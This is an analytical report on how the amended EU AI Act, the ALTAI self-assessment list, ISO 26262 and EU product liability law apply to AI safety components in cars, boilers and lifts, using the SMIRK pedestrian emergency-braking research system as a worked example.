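No automotive act of this kind appears to have existed when the EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Legislators still wrote in recital 27 that sector laws would incorporate the requirements "in due course". The duty to take the requirements into account has applied since 27 July 2026, so it covers any act the Commission adopts from now on. A supplier should check for new acts under the two vehicle Regulations, since one could change its obligations.

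Until such an act exists, a car component can be legally high-risk without having to meet Article 13 or 14, although existing vehicle rules, including UN regulations on driver supervision, still apply. Under Article 60a, a member state may let a company test a high-risk car component on the road to see whether it meets the Act's requirements, even though those requirements do not yet bind the company.

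### Three components put through the test

| Component | Why it is a safety component | Section of Annex I | Do Articles 13 and 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane assistance | Unexpected steering could cause a collision | B | Not directly |
| Pedestrian detector for emergency braking | It exists to prevent injury, and its errors endanger people | B | Not directly |
| Gas-boiler efficiency optimiser | In some designs, a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | A | Yes, from 2 August 2028, if a fault would be dangerous |

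**Lane assistance** is an example in the Commission's draft guidelines. A provider may intend it only to make driving more pleasant, which is not a safety function, but it still qualifies as a safety component because a malfunction could steer the car into a collision. The vehicle also needs type approval, in which a public authority approves a new model before sale, and this appears to satisfy the condition on third-party assessment. Lane assistance is therefore high-risk, but its provider has no direct duties under Articles 13 and 14 because cars are in Section B.

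The pedestrian detector is not in the draft. The closest example is a computer vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and triggers a safe stop to prevent injury. The Commission treats that system as having a safety function. A detector that a supplier sells for emergency braking has much the same purpose.

A supplier might instead market its network as a general-purpose image classifier and leave the safety purpose to the car maker. That would weaken the argument from purpose, but the network's errors would still matter once it was part of a braking system. The draft counts preventing a protective response as endangerment, and missing a pedestrian fits that description. A phantom detection could also endanger people. Like lane assistance, the detector is therefore a high-risk component in a Section B product.

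In the Commission's example, a boiler optimiser that adjusts combustion to save gas is a safety component if the boiler's design means that a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion, even though the optimiser's purpose is unrelated to safety. A system that only schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

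The optimiser's legal status can therefore depend on the rest of the boiler. If a separate conventional safety device reliably shuts off the gas whatever the optimiser does, the provider has a good argument that a fault in the optimiser endangers nobody. If there is no such device, and the boiler needs third-party assessment, the optimiser is high-risk and Articles 13 and 14 apply directly. The Act's binding oversight requirements can apply to an efficiency feature in a boiler before they apply to a pedestrian detector.

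### Whether the examples still hold

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, two months before the amended definition took effect. The Act had required it to issue guidelines by 2 February. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called the guidance a draft.

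The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a summary page on its AI Act website, still included the lane-assistance example after the amendment took effect. This is weak evidence of the Commission's current view, because the page also still quoted the 2024 definition.

The text of the law is a better reason to think the example will last. Lane assistance stays in scope under Article 6(1b) because a malfunction could injure people, even though the feature might look like "user assistance" or "convenience" under Article 6(1a). The same reasoning applies to the boiler. The vision system in the robot's work area should also remain a safety component, since the new definition of a safety function is almost word for word the one in the draft. However, the consequence for that system has changed because machinery is now in Section B.

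Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but Secure Privacy expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a starting point. It advises companies that classify a system differently to keep a record of their reasons.

### The car industry's objection

The VDA, a German car industry association of more than 650 manufacturers and suppliers, objected to Article 14 while the Act was still a draft. In its July 2023 position paper, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, it warned that human oversight could impede emergency braking and lead to serious accidents. For example, if a driver had to confirm each braking command, the car would often brake too late.

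VDA also argued that people cannot always follow a system's decision logic, and that Level 3 and especially Level 4 systems are meant to make continuous human monitoring unnecessary. It found the word "oversight" unclear because the word could mean that a person must actually monitor the system or that a warning lamp is enough. It wanted lawmakers to limit the Article to basic requirements and to add a clarification or an exception for particular sectors.

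The final wording partly addresses this. Oversight has to suit the system's autonomy and context of use, and the abilities listed in Article 14 are required only as appropriate and proportionate. A provider could reasonably argue that a driver need not be able to veto an emergency stop in its last half-second. But people must still be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the Article does not define what that means for a function that acts for a second or two. It also leaves the question about the warning lamp unresolved.

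VDA also wanted a narrower definition of a safety component, limited to parts whose failure endangers people directly. Its example was a voice assistant whose nonsensical answers distract a driver, who then steers into oncoming traffic. VDA argued that the assistant should not count as a safety component because the driver's reaction is an essential part of the cause. The 2026 amendment did not add the word "directly", so such cases remain open to argument.

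For cars, VDA preferred rules within the existing approval system. It argued that manufacturers already use risk management for functions with and without AI, and that experience had shown no shortcomings during or after a product launch. It gave no data for that claim, and the gaps that Salay and colleagues found in ISO 26262 are evidence against it.

The case against sector exemptions starts from gaps in product law. In recital 37 of the 2026 Regulation, the European Union lists risks specific to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency, and argues that the Act complements product law on these points without duplicating it. Companies can add the AI checks to their existing risk and quality management systems, which weakens the complaint about double regulation.

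The same Regulation nevertheless moved machinery into Section B, because the AI Act and machinery law might overlap. It did so on the condition that machinery law gains equivalent requirements by August 2028. That condition answers much of the objection to an exemption, since it limits how long the gap can last. For cars, the Commission must take Articles 13 and 14 into account when it adopts rules on AI safety components, but the Act sets no deadline for adopting those rules.

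## Which questions apply to a pedestrian emergency-braking component

Until the EU adopts AI rules for cars, suppliers work through ALTAI by choice or because a customer wants it. Borg and colleagues expected car manufacturers to start demanding such assessments from their suppliers, and in 2021 tried one on SMIRK, their open-source research system for pedestrian emergency braking.

SMIRK has no commercial owner, so the paper uses a fictional one, Company X, a Tier 1 supplier that develops SMIRK to order for a major car manufacturer. This makes it possible to consider which questions a supplier should answer itself and which its customer should answer. The paper's descriptions of Company X's staff training and customer relations are therefore plans that no real company has tested.

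### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK builds on PeVi, an earlier system that detects pedestrians with radar and a camera and warns the driver. SMIRK also brakes. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a safety case for the pedestrian recognition in the first version, which runs only in a simulator. It works as follows:

1. The radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision.
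2. If that time is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a network with about 7.5 million parameters.
3. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of fixed rules rejects implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, SMIRK brakes at full power.

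The second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar kinds of image less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the detector's output is unreliable. The autoencoder and the fixed rules together form a runtime monitor, which Borg and colleagues call a safety cage.

The driver has no part in this sequence. SMIRK runs in the background and has no user interface of its own.

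### Four versions and eight authors

Borg and colleagues assessed a roadmap of four versions, because some answers depend on whether the car is connected to a network and whether it keeps learning.

| Version | Conditions | Data and learning |
|---|---|---|
| MVP (minimum viable product) | Straight road, perfect conditions, one pedestrian | Trained on synthetic images only, with no network connection |
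| Local (1.0) | Bends, slopes, varied weather, several pedestrians | Trained on real and synthetic images, with no need for a connection |
| Remote (2.0) | As for Local | Uploads data nightly, and Company X retrains the network and updates all cars |
| Federated (3.0) | As for Local | Retrains nightly in each car and shares the changes to the network with the other cars through the cloud |

The assessment had three steps. Two authors at Lund University studied ALTAI and the SMIRK documentation and drafted the answers. Two researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, refined the draft with them and added an ethical perspective. Four authors at the company Infotiv then reviewed the result from the industry's point of view, and all eight wrote up the findings.

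All the assessors had taken part in workshops within the SMIRK project, and none worked for a car manufacturer. The assessment is therefore a careful internal review. In several verdicts, the assessors pass work to the manufacturer, but no manufacturer's representative had a chance to object.

### The verdicts

ALTAI doesn't number its questions, so Borg and colleagues numbered them in order. Their numbers for autonomy and oversight (Q1.1 to Q1.11) and for transparency (Q4.1 to Q4.5) match ALTAI's order, but they initially label the last communication question Q4.5.1 and later Q4.5.3. Q4.5.3 is correct, since Q4.5 has three sub-questions.

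On autonomy, they ruled out Q1.2, on whether people might confuse the system with a human, because drivers interact with the car through the manufacturer's interface rather than with each subsystem. They also ruled out Q1.5 and Q1.6, on simulated social interaction, attachment, addiction and manipulation, because a driver-assistance system should not offer social interaction.

They kept the question on over-reliance (Q1.3) and answered that drivers must know whether SMIRK is within its operational design domain, perhaps from a dashboard light that shows when it is ready to intervene. Sounds would also work but might annoy people. The safety cage would supply the status, and the manufacturer would decide how to display it. The car should also tell drivers when it has braked for a pedestrian, so they understand the sudden stop. The safety cage is also the main protection against unintended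 interference with the driver (Q1.4), because it reduces phantom braking.

On oversight, they classed SMIRK as human-on-the-loop (Q1.7) because it needs no input or approval from the driver. It has no procedure for aborting a decision in the moment (Q1.10), so they concluded that Company X's developers must have proper training in oversight (Q1.8). The answer to Q1.9, on detecting and responding to harmful effects, depends on the version. Remote and Federated store images, radar data, outputs and the car's state for a set period and send them to Company X for analysis, while MVP and Local do not.

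Traceability (Q4.1) applies in full because accident investigators need to work back from an output to its causes. SMIRK would log every decision with its sensor input, and Company X would keep versions of its data. An investigator could then reproduce an output and find out whether the detector made a mistake or the safety cage rejected the image.

Explainability applies too. Company X would explain a particular decision whenever the manufacturer asked (Q4.2), and the manufacturer would survey its customers (Q4.3). Borg and colleagues say courts, insurers and government agencies may also want explanations. They rule out all the communication questions (Q4.4 and Q4.5), arguing that SMIRK does not communicate with the driver and that explaining the benefits and limits of automation is the manufacturer's job.

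Their paper gives no verdict on two questions, Q1.1 and Q1.11. Q1.1 partly concerns whether people might not realise that an algorithm made a decision. The proposed message after braking would partly address this. Q1.11 covers extra controls for self-learning systems. Omitting Q1.11 matters more because the Federated version changes its own network every night.

### What a missing interface proves

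A question does not apply if the component has no interface with the driver and the question concerns only people who interact directly with the component. SMIRK has no such interface, but only some of the questions are limited to people who interact directly with the component.

It is true of social interaction. Nobody can become attached to a braking system that never addresses them, or mistake it for a person.

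The question about over-reliance does apply, and Borg and colleagues rightly kept it. A driver can rely on the car to brake without knowing that it contains a detector. In the safety case, they treat phantom braking as much harder for a driver to control than a missed pedestrian. This assumes that the driver is watching the road, but a driver who trusts the system may watch less.

The design of the safety cage follows the same ranking. Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on simulated images kept back for the purpose:

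| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per 100 images, within 80 m | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The detector needed the safety cage to meet its limit on false positives, but with the cage the share of missed pedestrians rose about eighteenfold. The cage therefore resolves the question on interference but makes the one on over-reliance harder to answer, because more now depends on the driver. A supplier that assessed the two questions separately could answer each well and not notice the conflict.

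Most of the extra misses also involved one kind of pedestrian. Of the 2,762 additional images in which the system missed someone, 2,546 showed a man, and the only adult man in these test images was a construction worker. The development data contained no construction workers, so the autoencoder may have rejected him because he looked unfamiliar. Pedestrians depend on the detector more than anyone, and they have no interface with it either.

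These figures are counts of images, not accidents. In 25 simulated scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in all but two. However, once the safety cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in a single image can prevent braking.

The proposed dashboard light also has a problem, because it would need the safety cage to run all the time. In the published design, the cage checks an image only after the detector has reported a pedestrian on a collision course, so it cannot warn a driver ten minutes earlier that fog has taken the car outside its ODD. The 2021 study also describes SMIRK requesting that the driver take over when the cage rejects an image, but the published sequence contains no such step, and it is doubtful that a driver could respond in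 under four seconds.

### Where "not applicable" hides work

The second premise also fails for most of the communication questions. Q4.5.2 covers telling users about technical limitations, such as error rates. Borg and colleagues ruled it not applicable, yet they accepted an almost identical question in the section on accuracy (Q2.16), where Company X undertakes to report SMIRK's accuracy to the manufacturer. They add that Company X will help the manufacturer explain the system to customers. "Not applicable" here means that the manufacturer informs drivers, using facts that the supplier still has to provide.

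Similarly, they mark the accessibility questions as not applicable on the grounds that the manufacturer is responsible for accessibility. But if the manufacturer is responsible for it, the questions do apply.

They also ruled out the question on redress (Q7.8) because the driver remains ultimately responsible for the car. However, that question concerns applications that can harm individuals, and a pedestrian could be injured here. The driver's responsibility may decide who pays, but it does not ensure that anyone can detect and correct the detector's wrong decisions, which is part of what ALTAI means by redress.

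Some of the answers on oversight are weaker than they look. ALTAI's definition of human-on-the-loop includes monitoring a system in operation, but Company X could not monitor the Local version, which needs no connection. Local is the first version that meets the manufacturer's requirements, so it could be on the road for years before Remote replaced it. Unless the manufacturer passed on reports from drivers, Company X would be overseeing only its own design work. Training its developers might improve the next version, but would not help anyone abort braking that had already begun.

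Even the connected versions need help from the driver. They can find missed pedestrians by comparing the detector's output with what the driver did, since a driver who braked hard had probably noticed something. A phantom stop leaves no such evidence, so Borg and colleagues suggest letting drivers report it with a feedback button or voice control. SMIRK would then need a user interface to learn from phantom stops, which they consider its main hazard.

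The promise to explain decisions on request is also currently hard to keep. Borg and colleagues state in the safety case that SMIRK's models do not actively explain their outputs, so Company X could supply only its records unless it added an explanation method.

### The same questions for a whole car

Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) applied ALTAI to the vehicle as a whole in *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They also considered assessing each layer separately, from locating the car to understanding the scene and planning a path. They accepted that this would deal better with the details of each problem, but chose to assess the whole vehicle because it was more feasible.

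Several questions that look empty or narrow for a braking component have a real answer at this level.

| Question | SMIRK as a component | The automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing the system with a human (Q1.2) | Not applicable | Possible when a person might be driving the car remotely |
| Form of oversight (Q1.7) | On the loop | In the loop at Levels 1 and 2, on the loop at Level 3, out of the loop at Levels 4 and 5 |
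| Training for oversight (Q1.8) | For the supplier's developers | For drivers, with minimum standards |
| Explaining decisions (Q4.2) | On the manufacturer's request | For people inside and outside the car, developers, approval authorities and insurers |
| Telling users what they are dealing with and its limits (Q4.4, Q4.5) | Not applicable | Applicable, because the vehicle is an interactive system |

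The communication questions show the contrast best. Fernández Llorca and Gómez want the vehicle to tell its users that they are dealing with an AI system and to carry a marking that identifies it to other road users. They also argue that good information about risks reduces misuse by people who trust the system too much and disuse by people who trust it too little. The manufacturer needs the supplier's figures to provide that information about emergency braking.

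The difference over oversight is partly about definitions. Fernández Llorca and Gómez take their definitions from research on human-machine interaction, where a human-in-the-loop system carries out some tasks and then waits for a command before continuing. That does not describe Level 2 well, because a Level 2 feature keeps steering while the driver supervises. Their definition of human-on-the-loop, in which a supervisor can intervene if the system fails, seems to fit better. They assign no form of oversight to Level 0, which includes emergency braking under SAE's definitions.

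Fernández Llorca and Gómez also suggest that a pedestrian can be on the loop of a Level 4 or 5 vehicle, since stepping into the road makes it brake. This is a poor model of oversight for a detector like SMIRK's, because the pedestrian affects the car only if the detector works and cannot check that beforehand. They are more worried that pedestrians will learn that automated cars always stop, and will walk out in front of them. This is also over-reliance, but ALTAI's question on "end-users" leaves pedestrians out.

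The two studies use the same question codes for autonomy, oversight and transparency. Their codes for technical robustness differ by one, because Fernández Llorca and Gómez repeat a question there, about confusing an AI system with a human, that ALTAI does not repeat.

A project at the University of Graz took another route and wrote a new catalogue, VERDI, for Level 3 vehicles. It drew on ALTAI, an earlier catalogue for digital products, and studies in ethics, law, sociology and psychology. VERDI has six core areas, each with criteria and more detailed indicators, and it addresses manufacturers. Andrews and Veljanova (2021), in *Applying the HLEG's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, compared the core areas with the expert group's four ethical principles:

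| Expert group's principle | VERDI core areas that match it |
|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | Autonomy; privacy and data governance |
| Prevention of harm | Protection; privacy and data governance |
| Fairness | Fairness; responsibility and accountability |
| Explicability | Transparency |

In VERDI, transparency includes the provider's duty to tell users what the system does and where its limits are. Company X left this subject to its customer. Autonomy means that users can choose which automated functions to use and that the system respects other people's rights. For emergency braking, the manufacturer would decide whether the driver can switch the function off. VERDI has no separate core area for human oversight, which is surprising for Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over. The comparison covers only principles, so it cannot show whether an individual ALTAI question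 applies to a component.

### Four possible verdicts

Borg and colleagues sorted questions into applicable and not applicable. A supplier needs finer categories, because some questions that it cannot answer alone still require something from it. Four are enough:

- Met in the component: the supplier can satisfy the question and prove it with its own evidence.
- Supported by information: the manufacturer answers, but needs data or a signal from the component.
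- Transferred to the manufacturer: the manufacturer can answer without anything specific from the supplier.
- Inapplicable: the problem cannot arise in the finished car, whoever makes it.

A simple test is to imagine that one company builds the whole car, detector included. If the question would still need an answer, it is not inapplicable, and the remaining issue is who has the evidence. Applied to an ordinary car with SMIRK, the test gives these results:

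| Question | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion with a human (Q1.2, Q4.4) | Inapplicable | Nobody drives the car remotely, and SMIRK does not converse |
| Over-reliance (Q1.3) | Supported | SMIRK can report its ODD status, but the manufacturer designs the display and can study drivers |
| Unintended interference (Q1.4) | Met, given a target | The supplier can measure phantom braking, but needs a limit set for the whole vehicle |
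| Social interaction and attachment (Q1.5, Q1.6) | Inapplicable | SMIRK never addresses the driver |
| Monitoring for harmful effects (Q1.9) | Supported, in connected versions | Engineers need data from cars in use and reports of phantom stops |
| Aborting an operation (Q1.10) | Transferred | The manufacturer decides whether the driver can cancel the braking |
| Traceability (Q4.1) | Met | The supplier controls the logs, data and model versions |
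| Explaining decisions (Q4.2) | Supported | The supplier has the records, and the manufacturer has the contact with users |
| Surveying users (Q4.3) | Transferred | The supplier has no access to drivers |
| Purpose, limits and error rates (Q4.5) | Supported | Only the supplier can measure the detector's errors in detail |

Most of the original exclusions still apply. Of the questions in this table, only Q4.5 moves from "not applicable" to a category that requires work from the supplier. The finer categories mainly change how the remaining answers read. A project manager cannot tell from "applicable" alone whether Company X can finish the task by itself, and Company X cannot do so for over-reliance. Borg and colleagues also conclude that suppliers must tackle over-reliance, among other problems, together with manufacturers. This is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion, that appropriate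 safety and security certification would be enough to satisfy ALTAI.

Each verdict on whether a question applies holds only for one version of one product. For example, if the manufacturer added a voice assistant that chatted about why the car had braked, the questions on social interaction would apply to the car, and the assistant would need accurate information from SMIRK.

### How standards record a verdict

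ALTAI has no set way to record that a question does not apply. Three standards that a supplier may already use do, and each requires a reason.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and it includes a reference list of controls, which are measures such as documenting a system for its users. The organisation decides which controls it needs and writes a statement of applicability that justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It might justify leaving out a control because the risk assessment showed no need for it. The statement covers the organisation's management system, so it could show that Company X has a process for informing customers, but not that a particular manufacturer received the figures for a particular detector.

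ISO 26262 applies more directly to the product. It allows tailoring, in which a company omits a safety activity or performs it differently in a given project. The company has to define the change in its safety plan and explain why the remaining work is sufficient for functional safety. The ALTAI questions are not safety activities under ISO 26262, but a supplier can use the same method and, for each question it omits, give an argument that a reviewer can reject.

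UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, consists largely of prompts, which are topics that a safety case has to address. Developers cannot skip the mandatory prompts, but they can deviate from others if they justify it. Borg and colleagues suggest using the prompts as a checklist for SMIRK. They do not fit SMIRK perfectly, because UL 4600 mainly concerns products that work without human supervision, while SMIRK's safety case depends on an attentive driver.

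A statement of applicability marks each control as included or excluded, so a question that the supplier has transferred to another party can look the same as one that could never arise. ISO/IEC 42001 partly addresses this with a separate control on allocating responsibilities among an organisation, its suppliers and its customers. In an ALTAI assessment, the supplier could record in each entry who answers the question, what the supplier provides, which version the entry covers, and what would reopen it.

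For Q4.5, Company X might write that the manufacturer informs drivers, and that Company X supplies the rates of missed pedestrians and phantom braking by distance, light and type of pedestrian. The entry would need review whenever the network or the ODD changed. Borg and colleagues have Company X repeat the ALTAI assessment much as it recertifies SMIRK. That could work for the Local version, whose network stays the same between releases. In the Federated version, each car's network can change overnight, so the error rates in the entry may be out of date.

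## Dividing a requirement between supplier and manufacturer

A supplier that marks an ALTAI question as "supported by information" or "transferred to the manufacturer" has decided who should act, but the manufacturer may not know this. The supplier might expect the manufacturer to warn drivers about fog, while the manufacturer expects the detector to cope with fog. Car engineers had this problem long before neural networks, because a company that makes radar chips often doesn't know which cars will use them.

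### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 uses the term "safety element out of context" for a safety-related part that a supplier develops without a particular vehicle in mind. It can be a chip, a piece of software or a whole subsystem. Hazard analysis normally starts from a vehicle, and this supplier has none, so it replaces the missing information with assumptions:

1. The supplier assumes a use for the part and the safety requirements that come with that use, including an integrity level from A to D.
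2. It assumes how the rest of the car will behave, for example that the camera delivers ten images a second.
3. It develops and tests the part against these assumptions and lists them in a safety manual, together with the part's limits and instructions for integrating it.
4. The manufacturer analyses the hazards of the real car and checks each assumption against the results.
5. Where an assumption is false, engineers work out whether the difference matters. If it does, they change the car, change the part or choose another part.

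Until the manufacturer has checked the assumptions, the supplier's evidence shows only that the part is safe enough in a car that meets them, and the manufacturer's car may not. If the supplier has no target from the vehicle level, such as a maximum error rate, it can assume one too, and the manufacturer then has to confirm or correct it.

A supplier that develops to order, like the fictional Company X, can settle many of these points with its customer at the start. ISO 26262 requires the two companies to make a development interface agreement, which names the people responsible for safety at each company, assigns each activity, and lists the documents they exchange. The agreement does not replace the safety manual, because it may assign the fog tests to the supplier without stating how thick the fog should be. The manual may give a visibility limit but leave open who tests it.

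*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) argues that trained components belong in the same process as other safety-related software. They exchange data with that software and run on safety-related hardware, so companies have to integrate and test them with the rest of the system.

The assumptions behind a trained component are harder to write down than those behind a chip. A chip's manual can state a temperature range, and the manufacturer can measure the temperature. A pedestrian detector also depends on pedestrians looking like those in its training data, and no instrument measures that. A useful manual would therefore also list the kinds of people and scenes that the data lacked, such as construction workers, who were missing from the data that Borg and colleagues used to develop SMIRK.

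### A worked example

Suppose that a car has to tell the driver within one second when fog makes emergency braking unavailable. The component can recognise the fog but cannot reach the driver, while the manufacturer controls the dashboard but depends on the component to recognise the fog. They could split the requirement as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

| Company | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
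|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The component sends an "outside design domain" signal within 0.5 seconds of visibility falling below 100 metres | The camera works as specified, and the car tells the driver |
| Manufacturer | A light and a tone tell the driver within 0.5 seconds of the signal | The signal arrives on time and is rarely false |

At 50 km/h, the car travels about 14 metres in that second. The supplier could not give its guarantee with SMIRK's published design, because the safety cage in that design does not run continuously.

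If the supplier's guarantee is false, the component may send no signal because it has not recognised the fog. The dashboard then keeps showing that emergency braking is ready. This may be worse than having no light, since a driver who trusts the display has less reason to slow down. The manufacturer could test its dashboard for months without finding the fault, because the fault is in the supplier's component.

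If the manufacturer's guarantee is false, the signal arrives on time but the driver never learns of it. Perhaps the cheapest version of the car has no warning light, or a navigation message covers it. The component passes all the supplier's tests, and its log contains a correct signal. But these drivers don't know when they can't count on the brake, and the supplier left fog out of the design domain on the assumption that they would.

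If an agreement is loosely worded, both companies can keep their promises and the driver can still get the warning too late. For example, a supplier that promises a signal "within 0.5 seconds of detecting fog" can start counting after the component has averaged three seconds of images. The driver then gets the warning after four seconds, when the car has travelled about 56 metres.

The agreement also needs a limit on false signals. Without one, a component could send the signal constantly and never be late, but drivers would soon ignore the light. A component that has crashed sends nothing, and the car must not treat the lack of a signal as a sign that conditions are fine. One solution is for the component to send a regular status message and for the car to treat a missing message as "outside design domain".

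The two companies could miss most of these failures if each tested only its own parts. The manufacturer has to test the finished car in fog, measure how long the warning takes to appear after visibility drops, and check whether ordinary drivers understand it.

### What Article 25 of the AI Act adds

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the Act itself assigns some of the responsibility. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 25(3), the product manufacturer counts as the provider of a high-risk safety component if the component goes on the market with the product under the manufacturer's name or trademark. The same applies if the component goes into service under that name or trademark after the product is on the market, which could cover a feature added by a software update. A manufacturer that sells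 a boiler with a high-risk optimiser under its own name would therefore have to meet Articles 13 and 14, even if another firm wrote the software.

The manufacturer needs its supplier's help to comply with the Act. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. This requirement covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. Suppliers that make their tools or components public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

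Article 25 also covers suppliers that did not intend a high-risk use. For example, a lift manufacturer might turn a firm's general image classifier into a safety detector for people in the doorway. The lift manufacturer then becomes the provider, and the original firm has to cooperate. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 25(2) has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, providing sufficient technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The firm does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

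Article 25(4) has no such list, so companies may disagree about how much a manufacturer can demand. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a request is legitimate only if the provider needs the information to meet a specific obligation. The more a component influences the system's risks, the more information the provider should be able to request. On that view, the lift manufacturer could ask for a lot of information about the detector's errors but much less about the tool the supplier used to label images.

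Error rates are also commercially sensitive. Schnurr suggests that companies share performance data under non-disclosure agreements and let a trusted third party check the most sensitive material. Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this third-party check, but the companies could include it in their contract.

The door detector's supplier may have bought a pre-trained network from one company and labelled images from another, and the lift manufacturer may not know that either company exists. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and a supplier. Schnurr proposes that each company collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. This is more practical than asking the lift manufacturer to find every company involved, but it fails if any contract omits the duty to pass information on. He accepts that regulators still need to clarify how far the duties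 extend.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless their own marketing or conduct showed that they had accepted such uses. This would protect suppliers that know nothing about the final product, but it could leave manufacturers with fewer components they can document. The companies that gave the paper's series support or input include Apple and Microsoft, the kind of suppliers this exemption would help, though Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

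The 2026 amendments, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces them, make breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) subject to fines. Article 25 applies to components of Section A products from 2 August 2028.

Article 25 does not bind suppliers of car components, because it does not apply to Section B products such as cars. Future vehicle rules may not add similar duties, since the Commission only has to take Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III into account when it writes them, and Article 25 is in Section 3. For machinery, legislators added some duties from outside Section 2, including quality management and incident reporting, but not Article 25.

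A car maker and its supplier therefore have to create these duties by contract. They could add the three items in Article 25(2) to their development interface agreement.

### Liability for a defective component

Liability law applies to car components. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers software as well as physical products. Member States must turn it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market from that date. Earlier products stay under the 1985 Directive. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

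If a defective component makes a car defective, the injured person can claim full compensation from either the component maker or the car maker. The company that pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law. A contract between them, such as a development interface agreement, may affect which company finally bears the cost, but it cannot limit either company's liability to the injured person. Small software firms can get some protection if the manufacturer agrees in the contract not to recover money from them.

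A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product is meant to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This rule seems to fit emergency braking well.

The recitals also weaken two defences a car maker might try. Under recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the fog light would not excuse a defective brake. The same recital treats a machine user's lack of concentration as foreseeable. A court could apply that reasoning to drivers, in which case a safety manual that assumes constant attention might offer the car maker little protection.

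Component makers have a specific defence if they prove that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design or to instructions that its manufacturer gave them. Company X could use this defence if the car maker had left out the fog light, or had ordered a confidence threshold so high that the detector missed pedestrians, but not if Company X's own signal came too late.

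A supplier of a safety element out of context may have no customer instructions to cite, because it did not develop the part for a particular customer. It would have to cite the car's design instead, and its best evidence would be a safety manual stating the condition that the car maker ignored. A vague condition such as "use a suitable camera" would be weak evidence.

### Why records matter in court

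Component makers were already liable under the 1985 Directive, but the rules on evidence are new. Once a claimant has made a plausible case in court, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and courts can protect trade secrets. A pedestrian who has no right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act might obtain the log of a braking decision this way.

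The evidence may include documents the defendant has to compile for the case (European Union, recital 42). Courts can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could give the pedestrian something closer to an explanation than a raw log.

Courts must presume that a product is defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose.
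- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A missing log counts if the law required the product to keep one.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Proving a defect would be excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

In the last situation, courts can also presume the link between the defect and the damage. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and claimants can show that they face excessive difficulties without explaining how the AI system works.

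The defendant can rebut every presumption, but a supplier without good records might have no evidence to offer. In the fog example, stored images and the time of the signal could show that the component met its guarantee, and the agreement would show that warning the driver was the car maker's task.

The incentive to keep records has limits. A defendant only has to disclose evidence at its disposal, so a supplier that records little has little to disclose. A missing log leads directly to a presumption only if the law required the log. Records can also prove the claimant's case, for instance by showing that the detector gave a clearly visible person a score just below the threshold.

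A supplier that keeps records needs to keep them for a long time, because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and under recital 40 continuous learning can amount to one. For a car like SMIRK's Federated version, which retrains every night, the supplier would need to know which changes were substantial and keep the matching versions of the network.

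### An assessment without the supplier

*Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, 2026), a study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, examines a product recommender that a Norwegian marketplace for second-hand goods had bought ready-made. The marketplace had little information about the recommender, which suggests products based on users' browsing, previous purchases and demographic characteristics.

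The three researchers, who specialise in human-computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first tried out the questions about agency and oversight and discussed the difficulties. Each then completed the web version of ALTAI separately. Two senior employees of the marketplace, one in management and one in a technical role, completed a fourth assessment together.

The results differed widely. For transparency, the researchers' scores were zero, about 3 and about 3, while the marketplace gave itself about 4. For fairness, they ranged from zero to roughly 3. The four assessments agreed most closely on technical robustness and safety, where scores were generally low.

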